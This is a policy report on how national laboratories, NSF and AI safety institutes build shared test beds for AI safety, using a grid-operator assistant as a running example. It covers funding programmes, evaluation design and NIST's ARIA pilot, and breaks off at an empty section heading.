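# Shared test beds for AI safety: how national laboratories, research funders and AI safety institutes can build and run them together

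## What a shared AI test bed is and who takes part

A test bed for artificial intelligence (AI) is a facility where people test AI systems under controlled conditions. It consists of an environment, data, instruments, rules and staff, and it stays in place after each test so that people can test new models under the same conditions as earlier ones. A shared test bed is one that several organisations pay for, equip or use together. In the United States, the public bodies involved include the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research mainly at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The US and several other governments have also founded safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure them.

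"Test bed" is also used more loosely. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* uses "testbeds" to mean new computing systems, from single processors to hundreds of linked machines, that are often used to try out new chips. Seven national laboratories have dedicated AI systems of this sort. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) used "AI testbed" to describe a government institute. Experimental processors can form part of a test bed for AI safety, and an institute can run one, but a safety test also needs something for the AI system to act on and a way to record what the system does.

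One example is the control room of an electricity grid, where operators keep supply and demand in balance. Several laboratories have built assistants for these operators using large language models, which are programs trained on text that answer in ordinary language. *eGridGPT*, a technical report from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes one that analyses operating procedures, suggests actions, simulates them on a digital twin (a physics-based computer model of the grid) and recommends a decision. Such tools have begun to leave the laboratory. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI, a software vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, covers a 2026 conference panel on experience with them in the field. An operator who acts on bad advice could destabilise the grid. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025), an article from Idaho National Laboratory, lists what may go wrong,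 including plausible but incorrect recommendations and cyberattacks that manipulate the data or the model.

### The parts of a test bed

Suppose a utility wants to know whether such an assistant is safe for its operators to use. The testers must first decide whether to test the language model alone or the model with its tools and safeguards, because the choice changes the result. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant made of several agents, AI systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps. The assistant takes its numbers from established engineering software and checks them before the user sees them. Testing only the language model would miss that check. Results for the whole assistant with one language model would also establish little about the same assistant with a different one.

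The environment is everything the assistant can observe or affect. It can be a digital twin, a mock control room, or real lines and switches. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can handle up to 138 kilovolts. A simulation can easily repeat a rare storm a thousand times, but physical equipment can fail in ways that the simulation's developers didn't think to include.

That environment contains data such as operating procedures, past control records, alarms and weather forecasts. The testers need to keep some of this material from developers and the public (held-back data), because a model that has trained on the answers will look better than it is. They may also have to use synthetic data instead of real records. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) presented its grid assistant ChatGrid, the tool displayed synthetic data from a simulation to protect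 the real grid. Synthetic data are easier to share, but it is not yet known how the assistant would behave with a real utility's untidy logs.

The instruments include electrical meters and a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. What the harness records matters because a tester who does not look at every step may miss a serious mistake. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where earlier test methods checked only whether the final booking was correct. A grid assistant could likewise propose a step that would overload a line, withdraw it, and then restore power to a district.

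A protocol fixes in advance which situations the assistant will face, how often, and what counts as failure. For example, a protocol that tested demand only up to the extreme winter peak for Texas would have left out the winter storm of February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the typical winter peak as 57 gigawatts and the extreme winter peak as 67, but the actual peak during the storm was 69.

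Containment is the technical and organisational limits that keep the system under test from affecting anything outside the test. Here it means that the assistant's commands can reach only the test lines or the digital twin, not the utility's live controls or the open internet. The limits must also cover the confidential data the assistant reads.

The last part of a test bed is its people. Some run the facility and have the authority to stop a test. Others are its users, and when the AI is an assistant that only gives advice, the test also measures their reactions. Huffman quotes Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at the Idaho laboratory, on AI recommending actions that human experts would know not to take. A test can show whether a particular operator would reject such a recommendation at four in the morning.

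### Benchmarks, evaluations, red teams and sandboxes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the grid assistant, it might consist of several hundred written problems with known solutions, and anyone with a copy could run it without a test grid or an operator. Argonne's own trial of GridMind was close to this. The researchers ran the assistant on standard grid models, using several language models in turn, and assessed its accuracy, speed and reliability. They report consistently correct results, but these are the developer's own evidence about the assistant's calculations and do not show how operators would use it under pressure.

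An evaluation is one planned measurement. It could use the benchmark, or it could put twenty operators through a simulated ice storm and count how often they accept a recommendation the testers know is wrong. The test bed remains after the evaluation ends, so a second team can repeat the exercise on a rival product.

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. They might plant false entries in the operator logs and see whether the assistant bases a plan on them. A successful attempt shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it would matter in ordinary service. Red teams can work inside a test bed, and DOE staff use the laboratories' systems for red teaming.

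A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a company try a new product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. For example, an energy regulator might let a utility use the assistant in one live district for six months. The utility would gain permission and advice on complying with the law, while customers in that district would bear some of the risk. A contained test grid exposes no customers to that risk. It produces measurements, which the regulator could ask to see before opening the sandbox.

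### An early proposal

The idea of a shared government facility predates the current generation of chatbots. In January 2022, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a federal test bed for the AI systems that agencies buy and use to serve the public, from simple rule-based programs to models that learn from data. The proposal came out of a joint project of the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress. Huang used "test bed" to mean, broadly, a facility where expert staff rigorously evaluate one type of technology using a variety of tools and methods.

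She was concerned about brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail outside the conditions they learned from. One of her examples was software for detecting a collapsed lung, which was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different.

Under the proposal, an agency would submit each model with an information packet. The packet would cover the model's purpose and designer, the data used to build it and how the designer obtained them, the proxies the model uses for success, and the people it affects. A team of engineers, lawyers, economists and other specialists would then decide how to test the model and write a report card. The report card would include the test method and the reasons for choosing it, the results, ways the model could malfunction, and recommendations for monitoring it in use. For the grid assistant, the packet might show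 that all the training logs came from a region with mild winters, so the team would know to test how the assistant handles a freeze.

Huang proposed that NIST host the test bed, with staff from the General Services Administration's AI centre, which helps agencies adopt AI, and that it learn from Argonne's AI test bed, which was then about to open. She argued against uniform tests and metrics because AI systems differ so much in use and effect. Her argument is sound for systems as different as a benefits calculator and a park guide, but weaker for two grid assistants competing for the same contract, because a buyer could not tell which is safer from report cards based on different tests. A common set of scenarios with extra tests for each product would meet both needs, though it would take more time. The proposal also does not explain how NIST, a non-regulatory agency, would get the power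 to require packets from other agencies, and it does not estimate the cost.

### Who takes part

Laboratories supply secure computing, sensitive data and subject experts. DOE describes its test beds as neutral ground that can host sensitive data. It has systems for open, controlled unclassified and classified work, and other agencies can use some of them. The Idaho laboratory adds high-voltage equipment and the engineers who run it. Its initiative on AI in the grid, TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience), is modelled on an earlier DOE programme that tests industrial control systems for security flaws. Participation in TAIGR will be voluntary, and experts from utilities, laboratories and government will vet the methods.

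Funders contribute money and attach conditions to it. DOE's Grid Deployment Office pays for AMARANTH, the first project to grow out of TAIGR. NSF, which describes itself in *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder of AI research, has a test-bed programme for sites outside government. Funders seldom operate the facility, but their grant terms can determine who may use it, what its staff must publish and how long it will last.

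Measurement and safety institutes bring methods and access to models, which is often harder to get. The US centre at NIST is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and works on methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported agreements in May 2026 that let the centre examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. A single utility would be unlikely to get such terms. An international network of ten members, including the UK and the European Union, also cooperates on methods.

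Universities, companies and public services provide the sites and the users. Utilities, equipment vendors, federal regulators and academics attended TAIGR's first workshop, a two-day event where many vendors admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the tools they wanted to sell. NIST runs a consortium on AI measurement with more than 280 organisations. Members can contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

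Many of these bodies have changed their names. Carvao (2025) dates the end of the US AI Safety Institute to an announcement of 3 June 2025, and the Department of Commerce kept its successor within NIST. The next change followed an executive order to rename AI as "super intelligence", so "SI" on recent federal pages means AI. Dinner (2026) traced the order through NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the international network was also renamed.

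| Earlier name | Later name | Date of change |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026, by 12 October |
| UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
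| AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | 29 May 2026 |
| National Renewable Energy Laboratory | National Laboratory of the Rockies | By December 2025 |

### Reasons to share and reasons to hold back

The clearest reason to share a test bed is cost. Most of the expense of a test grid comes before the first test, and testing a tenth assistant adds little. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and would struggle to build a high-voltage grid with that, let alone a hospital ward and a biology laboratory. Scarce expertise is another reason. A good test of the grid assistant needs people who understand protective relays and people who understand language models, and the Idaho workshop exposed a gap in the industry's knowledge.

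Some data cannot be moved, so the model has to be brought to the data. One trusted site can receive several models. In a presentation on its grid assistant, the National Laboratory of the Rockies said the hurdles included the non-disclosure agreements that protect grid data and the utilities' security standards, which it summed up as "No cloud". Federated learning is an alternative for training, in which each data holder trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. NIST has released an open-source test bed for a version of federated learning with added privacy protection.

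Sharing also makes results comparable. If two laboratories test two assistants on different storms with different scoring rules, a utility cannot tell whether the better score reflects the product or the test. A common protocol removes that doubt, but the result still may not hold elsewhere, as with the collapsed-lung software, so a shared facility needs trials at more than one site.

The partners may want different things from the same facility. CAISI concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. A utility worries about a wrong recommendation during routine operations, a vendor wants a result it can show to customers, and DOE's computing test beds exist in part to find faster hardware. The partners compete for the same staff and machine time to pursue these aims.

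Secrecy is a further obstacle, since an organisation that contributes data or a model may learn little in return. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had released no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began to ask why in August 2026. Some results need protection, such as a working method for attacking a grid, but partners will still want to agree beforehand on what each gets to see.

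Joint decisions take longer, and they depend on people staying in their jobs. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a White House official's complaint about coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That is one side's account of a dispute over control, but a laboratory that needs a signature from such a partner has reason to expect delay.

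A mistake in a shared facility can also affect every partner's results. If the digital twin contains a wrong relay setting, every assistant trained or tested on it may pass for the wrong reason. If the harness logs only final answers, no partner will see a dangerous step that came before them. Separate facilities would probably produce different results, which would prompt someone to investigate. Partners can keep part of that protection if a second site, with its own software and staff, reruns a sample of the tests.

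## How science funders start real-world test beds

A second site with its own staff and software needs a funder. For university sites in the United States, the funder is often NSF, which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. NSF runs no laboratories itself, so it influences a test bed mostly through the conditions it writes into its awards.

In one recent programme, NSF gave research teams a little over $2 million in total to plan test beds for trying AI with real users. In another, it is putting $380 million into a network of automated laboratories, and it made common interfaces a condition of the funding.

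### The 2024 call for planning grants

The smaller programme began with NSF's *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, a 2024 letter to researchers (NSF 24-111). The heads of NSF's computing and technology directorates signed it and named two problems. Developers too often deploy AI systems before anyone fully understands how the systems affect users. Evaluators also often use samples too small for the results to hold beyond a few uses. A trial of the grid assistant with six operators at one utility would have the second problem, since a utility with older equipment and a different climate could learn little from it.

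They also said that researchers know how to build AI systems on fixed data, but that continuously changing data, such as live readings from sensors across a city, are much harder to work with. A test on last year's records would not reveal this difficulty.

NSF wanted applicants to extend existing test beds. These could be NSF's own research centres, sites that other federal agencies had paid for, or facilities belonging to states, cities and companies. To make a site "AI-ready", a team would add technical staff and experts in the field, who would help outside researchers connect their systems to it and work with its front-line staff. NSF hoped this would cut the time and money researchers spend on entering an unfamiliar field. Eligible fields included transport, telecommunications, control of power grids, health care, criminal justice, social services, public safety, farming, manufacturing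 and autonomous laboratories.

A planning grant was worth up to $100,000 a year for two years. Recipients would use it to form a team, plan the facility, collect some pilot data, and write plans for governing and managing it. Universities, non-profit organisations and Tribal Nations could apply. They first had to send NSF an outline and receive an email encouraging them to submit a proposal. Proposals were due by 13 November 2024. NSF stated that a planning grant did not commit it to fund the test bed afterwards.

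On safety, NSF asked for "living labs" where researchers could study how AI affects people and communities, including any harm. The researchers would assess risks to security, safety, privacy and fairness, and help organisations deploy AI under established risk-management frameworks. They would also develop red-teaming techniques and measure how well they work. Measuring them is useful because a red team may find nothing either because the system is sound or because its methods are weak. At a standing site, engineers could plant known faults and count how many each technique finds.

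All of this described the later facility, and a planning team did not have to carry out a risk assessment or a red-team exercise. NSF set no minimum number of users, no common measures and no rule that testers be independent of developers. It was thinking mainly of researchers trying out new AI methods, whereas a utility choosing between two commercial products would want a tester with no stake in either.

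### The awards of August 2025

NSF announced the awards on 6 August 2025, almost nine months after the deadline. It gave the total as over $2 million and described four of the projects. Each project could receive no more than $200,000, so the total implies at least ten projects. *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds* (Brooks, 2025) reported four recipients in one sentence and five in another, but NSF had presented its list as only a selection.

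The announcement did not list individual award amounts. NSF's *Planning* record for the Rutgers project shows $200,000, the maximum award. Iowa State University, which was not in the announcement, received the same amount for its farm project, AI-AgARENA, according to that project's NSF *Planning* record.

| Project | Lead | Field | Planned site | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRWAI | Rutgers University–New Brunswick | Wireless networks | COSMOS, a city-scale wireless test bed in West Harlem, New York | $200,000 |
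| AI4Ag | Cornell University | Farming and food | Cornell Agricultural Systems test bed | At most $200,000 |
| TRACE | University of Maryland, Baltimore County | Disaster response | Not named in the announcement | At most $200,000 |
| SmartSenseAI Lab | University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | Self-driving vehicles and drones | Mcity 2.0, a test bed for autonomous transport | At most $200,000 |
| AI-AgARENA | Iowa State University | Farming | Linked farm test beds in Iowa, Arizona and Ohio | $200,000 |

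Another project, DHARMA.AI, aims to join several existing wireless test beds into one virtual platform. NSF's *Collaborative Research* record lists $50,000 for it, which is probably one partner's share of a joint award.

The projects differ in how directly they address the problem NSF had named. The Michigan team plans complete driving scenarios in which vehicles, pedestrians and roadside equipment interact, so a test there could show how people react to a self-driving car as well as how the car performs. TRACE also focuses on users, since it is meant to help search and rescue teams make decisions. STAIRWAI mostly concerns network performance. The Iowa State project addresses the problem of small samples, because researchers could try one method on different crops, soils and climates in three states.

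None of these six projects is in health care, criminal justice or social services, though some of the other awards may be. In these fields, a bad decision can deprive someone of treatment, freedom or income. They are also harder to enter because hospitals and courts must protect confidential records and the people in them.

### From safety to US leadership

The programme's stated purpose changed between the call and the awards. In the title of its 2024 announcement, NSF said the initiative would advance the "safety and security" of AI. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called for rigorous testing of AI that makes decisions about people or comes into contact with them. The announcement cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had told NSF to help make test beds available. (NSF misprinted the order's number as 14410.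 It was 14110.)

President Trump rescinded that order before NSF made the awards. On 23 July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI policy documents, recommends that DOE and NSF invest in test beds for "piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings". Researchers would use them to develop prototypes and "translate them to the market". The plan calls for broad teams and names farming, transport and health care as examples, but gives no budget or deadline. The recommendation is in the plan's section on evaluating AI, so testing was still part of the purpose.

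In a statement on the plan, NSF promised that within weeks it would unveil test beds to evaluate real-world AI systems "with transparency and rigor". It announced the awards two weeks after the plan, under a title about accelerating US leadership. NSF now presented them as carrying out the plan, partly in the plan's own words. It still mentioned reliability and evaluation outside controlled settings, and described some projects as making vehicles or farm technology safer, but it no longer mentioned privacy, fairness, harm to communities or red teaming. The emphasis on US leadership has lasted, and NSF now gives US global leadership and economic competitiveness as aims of its AI funding.

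The new wording probably had little effect on the teams' plans, because they had written their proposals in 2024 in response to the earlier letter. It may have affected which proposals NSF chose, and it will probably affect what teams emphasize when they next apply for funding. A test bed can serve both purposes, since an unreliable product is hard to sell, but the purposes conflict when a test goes badly and the developer wants to launch anyway. The rules on who may stop a test and who may publish its results therefore matter more than the title of a press release.

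In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was relying on NSF to develop test beds while "gutting" the agency. Lack of money is a plausible reason for the small scale of the AI-ready programme. But a year later NSF committed $380 million to another kind of test bed, so its priorities must also have been a factor.

### A network of automated laboratories

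That other test bed is the Programmable Cloud Laboratories programme. In a programmable cloud laboratory, a scientist writes an experiment as a program and sends it over the internet, and automated instruments carry it out. In some of these, called "self-driving" laboratories, AI also analyses the results and chooses the next experiment. NSF published the call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025), a week before the Action Plan came out, but later described this programme too as implementing the plan.

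NSF announced a budget of up to $100 million and expected to make four to six awards, each of up to $5 million a year for four years. Each award would support a node, a laboratory at one physical location. Only organisations that already had shared instruments or similar laboratories could apply, and they could not spend the money on buildings. In a bulletin on the call, NSF described the programme and the AI-ready test beds as parts of a plan for several platforms where researchers could refine new technologies in realistic settings.

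In July 2026 NSF announced awards to 20 teams totalling $380 million, an average of $19 million each. NSF did not explain the increase. The nodes work in fields from biology and chemistry to metals and electronics, and DOE national laboratories take part in several of them. Penn State received $20 million and leads a group of 21 partners from industry and other institutions. Boston University (2026) also reported a $20 million award. Georgia Tech received $18.1 million for a node at its Advanced Manufacturing Pilot Facility, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech to lead $18.1M AI-powered national research lab* (2026). The university plans to connect more than 100 pieces of equipment and expects over 400 researchers from 150 organisations to use them, more than half remotely.

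NSF designed this network to speed up science, and AI safety is a small part of it, but some of its requirements would suit a safety test bed. Applicants had to propose trials to test whether automated methods are reliable and whether others can reproduce the results. They also had to plan how to analyze failures and assess each node's safety and security. A system that chooses its own chemical or biological experiments could make something dangerous, so the nodes must control access, monitor use and follow federal policies on hazardous biological research. NSF also hopes that potential users will trust results from a neutral site enough to do less testing of their own.

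NSF's award terms require each node to offer remote access to its instruments through open, standardised interfaces, which are published rules for how programs exchange commands and data. Each node must also follow shared standards for checking instruments, describing data and using AI models. Every automated experiment must produce a detailed report of its methods, quality checks and analysis, so that researchers at other nodes can examine or repeat it. The nodes must share data from the start, including calibration records, which help researchers tell whether two instruments disagree because of the samples or the instruments themselves.

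NSF left the nodes to develop the standards together after the awards, and told applicants to set aside staff time and money for this work. Scientists who run the instruments are more likely than officials to write rules that work. However, applicants had to accept standards that did not yet exist, and the growth from six nodes to 20 makes agreement harder. The number of pairs of laboratories that might want to exchange an experiment rises from 15 to 190. A biology laboratory and a metals laboratory may be able to share little beyond the format of their records.

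The programme is also growing, which will test the interfaces. *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives* describes a forthcoming call, worth up to $75 million over five years, for new instruments to join the network. The condition will have worked if the makers of those instruments can connect them to several nodes without rewriting the software each time.

### What a funder can require

A funder of AI test beds could use similar conditions. The most direct is to pay in stages, so that the funder can stop between them. NSF does this in its National Quantum Virtual Laboratory, a programme to build shared facilities for quantum technology. Nine teams are at the design stage. The five that NSF chose in June 2026 will each receive $4 million over two years to refine their plans, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Adds 5 Teams to Quantum Virtual Lab Design Competition* (2026). NSF expected to choose the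 first teams for the next stage, implementation, later in 2026 if Congress provides the money. It can therefore compare several designs before paying to implement any of them.

NSF funds the cloud laboratories through cooperative agreements, under which the agency stays involved after the award. It releases each year's funds only if money is available and the node has made enough progress. Early users should have access within a year, and each node should be able to help outsiders run new experiments within two years. The teams and NSF staff agree on the exact criteria for each stage. In an AI test bed, a first stage could end with a pilot in which operators use the grid assistant during a simulated storm. The funder might refuse to pay for the second stage if an outsider could not reconstruct from the logs what the assistant did.

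A funder's threat to stop paying becomes somewhat less effective once many people use a facility, because stopping would hurt those users as well as the managers. Funders therefore do better to set their hardest conditions early.

Shared standards could build on existing guidance. In July 2026 the international network of safety institutes completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, and keep model settings and scoring comparable. It also covers logging and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. A science funder could require every site to report these items, which would help readers see whether two results are comparable. To connect the grid assistant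 to a second utility's equipment, the sites would still need an interface of the kind the cloud laboratories are trying to agree on.

Open data is another common condition, and a philanthropic funder is paying to extend it in the cloud laboratories. Moss (2026), the Astera Institute's science policy lead, writes in *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* that the institute will contribute up to $20 million and help the teams publish machine-readable data quickly. NSF gave the contribution as "upwards of $20 million", making that figure a minimum rather than a maximum. $20 million is about 5% of what NSF is paying. Astera is supporting open science rather than AI evaluation, but the arrangement shows how a smaller funder can influence a large public programme by paying for one task that the main grants might neglect.

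In an AI safety test bed, an open-data rule needs exceptions for held-back test items and for confidential records such as a utility's. Canada's safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material. A funder could require the site to publish its protocol, scoring rules and a count of failures while withholding the test items and private records. Similarly, the Action Plan would require federally funded researchers to disclose the data their AI models use only when those data are neither proprietary nor sensitive.

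Funders can also decide who must take part. For the AI-ready test beds, NSF encouraged teams that combined AI researchers, experts in the field and the staff of an existing site. Each cloud laboratory needed a senior member with expertise in data management and AI. In a 2024 letter, NSF also said the test beds would bring in private AI laboratories, civil society and outside evaluators, but it did not require any of them. For a safety test bed, the outside evaluator may be the most important partner, because the site's staff and the system's developer both have reasons to hope for a good result. An agreement with the developer also matters, because a well-equipped site will be of limited use for testing a commercial model if the company refuses access or forbids publication.

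The last condition is a plan for operating without federal money once the grant ends, which NSF made a key criterion in choosing its cloud laboratories. The requirement discourages facilities that close after four years, but it could cause problems in safety testing, because a site that depends on fees from developers has a reason not to upset them. A funder might do better to keep paying for a core set of independent tests.

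### Whether plans become facilities

Planning grants pay for plans rather than facilities, and one can object to them for that reason. In August 2025 NSF wrote that Cornell "will build" a living lab and that upgrades at Michigan would allow new kinds of test, but the individual award records are more modest. Rutgers will demonstrate the design of a test bed, and NSF describes the product of the Iowa State project as a "planning roadmap". The largest planning grant is one hundredth of the largest cloud laboratory award, and $100,000 a year won't pay for much more than one researcher.

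No second stage seems to have followed so far. A web search in October 2026 found no call for full AI-ready test bed proposals and no construction award, although NSF may have signalled its intentions in budget papers or elsewhere.

There is still a case for planning first. Most of these teams are adding to existing infrastructure, so Mcity and the wireless network in West Harlem will remain even if NSF never funds the AI part. The teams mostly lack staff, agreements and test methods, which a plan can settle. If a team spends $200,000 and learns that farmers won't share their data, a funder avoids finding this out after spending $20 million. The pilot data could also be useful to other researchers, if the teams publish them.

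NSF made large awards to the cloud laboratories without first running a round of planning grants under the same programme. It had held workshops on the idea in 2023 and early 2024, and it limited the competition to organisations that already had instruments. Skipping the planning grants was quicker for laboratories, which already had automated equipment and experienced users. It might not work for a hospital or a city, where the people who would live with the test have not yet agreed to it, so a planning grant makes more sense there.

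Planning grants are more likely to lead to further work when applicants know what the next stage is. The quantum teams know there is an implementation phase, even though Congress has not guaranteed the money. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), a call for regional computing hubs, invites planning proposals from states that aren't ready to submit full ones, and full proposals are due again every November. NSF has also turned a pilot into a longer-lasting programme. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NSF's scheme to give researchers access to computing and data, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gained an operations centre in September 2026, though the scheme still lacks permanent status in law.

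The AI-ready teams have no such date to work towards. Iowa State's planning grant ends on 31 July 2027. NSF made the cloud laboratory awards a year after the call. On that timetable, it would have had to publish a new call by the summer of 2026 for money to arrive as the planning grant runs out. Unless NSF moves faster or extends the grants, the Iowa State team may have to find other money to keep its staff while it waits.

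## How a test in a real setting is designed

Indiana University and Instructure, the company that makes the Canvas learning platform, are planning TOPSAIL, a test bed for AI tools in education that grew out of NSF's 2024 call, and are working out how to design its tests. NIST has gone further and run a pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that studies what happens when people use AI applications. The most rigorous example is a randomised trial in a biology laboratory, which tested whether large language models help beginners with practical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

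### What each kind of test can show

Testers can examine a model alone, put it in a simulated environment, or watch real users work with it. A test of the model alone is usually a benchmark. If the grid assistant's language model gives the wrong order for switching lines back on, the testers know the error came from the model, but not whether an operator would have noticed it.

In a simulated environment, the system's actions affect only the simulation. If the assistant opens a virtual power line, the digital twin calculates which other lines overload. Testers can therefore try actions that would be too dangerous on live equipment. However, the results depend on how accurate the simulation is, and volunteers at a mock control desk may act differently because they know that no hospital will lose power.

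In a field test, people use the system for their own work. This can reveal slow changes, such as operators who check the assistant's advice in the first week but have stopped by the sixth. But the testers control much less, and serious failures may be too rare to appear. If an assistant gives no dangerous advice in 300 uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

ARIA has three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a script of prepared prompts. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their guardrails, the rules on what an application may tell users and must withhold. Field testers chatted with the applications until they felt they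 had the information they needed.

The pilot's scenarios were harmless stand-ins for serious risks. A chatbot that had to avoid television spoilers stood in for one that holds private or dangerous information. A travel planner represented the risk of confident false statements, and NIST (2025) gave red teamers the example of getting it to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. A meal planner represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Even the field tests were partly simulations. Testers did not have to cook the meals or take the trips, and NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* described the setting as "simulated real-world conditions".

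NIST produced risk scores from 0 to 10 by combining the testers' answers with the judgements of expert annotators who read the conversations. A higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work as it should. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) discusses the scores for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
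|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst at a different level. With scripted prompts alone, the television guide would have looked about half as risky as it did in field testing. The overall score is the highest of the three, so one weak measurement can determine it. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a script of only eight prompts, and averaging the three levels would have given 4.2. Readers cannot use the table to rank the applications, because each had a different task and NIST had not yet worked out the uncertainty in the scores.

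### Choosing the outcome

Testers should decide before they start what will count as the main result, and it should be as close as possible to what they want to know. Users' opinions are easy to collect but can be a poor measure of it. In ARIA's field tests, users' answers on whether the television guide had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0, the lowest possible. Annotators who read the conversations gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. Their category was broader, since it included withholding harmless information, which may partly explain the gap. But someone who has not seen a series may also not recognise a spoiler, just as a grid operator may be satisfied with advice that was wrong.

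Opinions of a tool can also change while the tool stays much the same. Between week two and week eight of the biology trial, participants who had language models became less convinced that the models helped, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Experts cannot always tell whether an application has violated a guardrail. In one set of 741 ARIA judgements, annotators could not decide in 111 cases. A scoring guide with worked examples would reduce that number, and having two annotators score the same conversation would show how much they disagree.

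Hong and colleagues avoided most of this by measuring what participants produced in the laboratory. The trial had five tasks, and the main outcome was success in all three core ones. This was close to the real concern, whether a beginner can get through the whole sequence. But somebody who nearly finished counted the same as somebody who never began, so the researchers also recorded intermediate steps.

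For the grid assistant, the main outcome might be whether an operator restores power within 30 minutes without overloading a line. The testers could also count how many wrong recommendations each operator accepts. They should run a small pilot first, because they will learn little about the assistant from the main outcome if nearly every operator succeeds or nearly every one fails.

### The comparison group

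Suppose students who use an AI tutor get better marks than those who don't. The tutor may have helped them, or successful students may be more likely to use it. EDUCAUSE's *Building Terracotta* describes this problem for online learning activities in general. Random assignment deals with it by using chance to decide who gets the tutor, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. *Embedding Experiments* (Motz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) discusses running such experiments in real educational settings. Motz later led the development of Terracotta, the software at the centre of TOPSAIL.

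Terracotta is a plug-in for Canvas. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *The Canvas+Terracotta LMS-Based Experimental Education Research Platform*, a teacher or researcher can use it to collect consent, randomly assign students to different versions of an online activity, and export the data without identifying details. The teacher prepares one version of each assignment for each condition. In a test of an AI tutor, one version might include the tutor and the other might include the usual written hints.

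Assigning individual students works less well if they help each other, because a student with the tutor may pass its explanations to a friend without it. The tutor then looks less useful than it is. Researchers can instead assign whole classes, or whole shifts in a control room, but they need many more participants because thirty students with the same teacher provide less information than thirty with different teachers.

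The testers must also decide what the comparison group gets. In the biology trial, both groups could search the internet but only one could use language models, so the trial measured what the models added to web searches. A grid test could similarly compare operators who have the assistant with operators who have their current software and manuals. ARIA's field testers all used the applications, so their scores cannot show whether the applications helped more than an alternative such as a cookbook.

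Keeping AI away from a comparison group is becoming harder. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's own devices and network, and participants could do their research only during sessions. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. A school would have much less control over what students do on their phones at home.

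Participants will usually know whether they have the AI system, but the people who score their work don't need to know. In the biology trial, two coordinators collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them together before anyone assessed them. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check for tampering.

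### Finding enough of the right people

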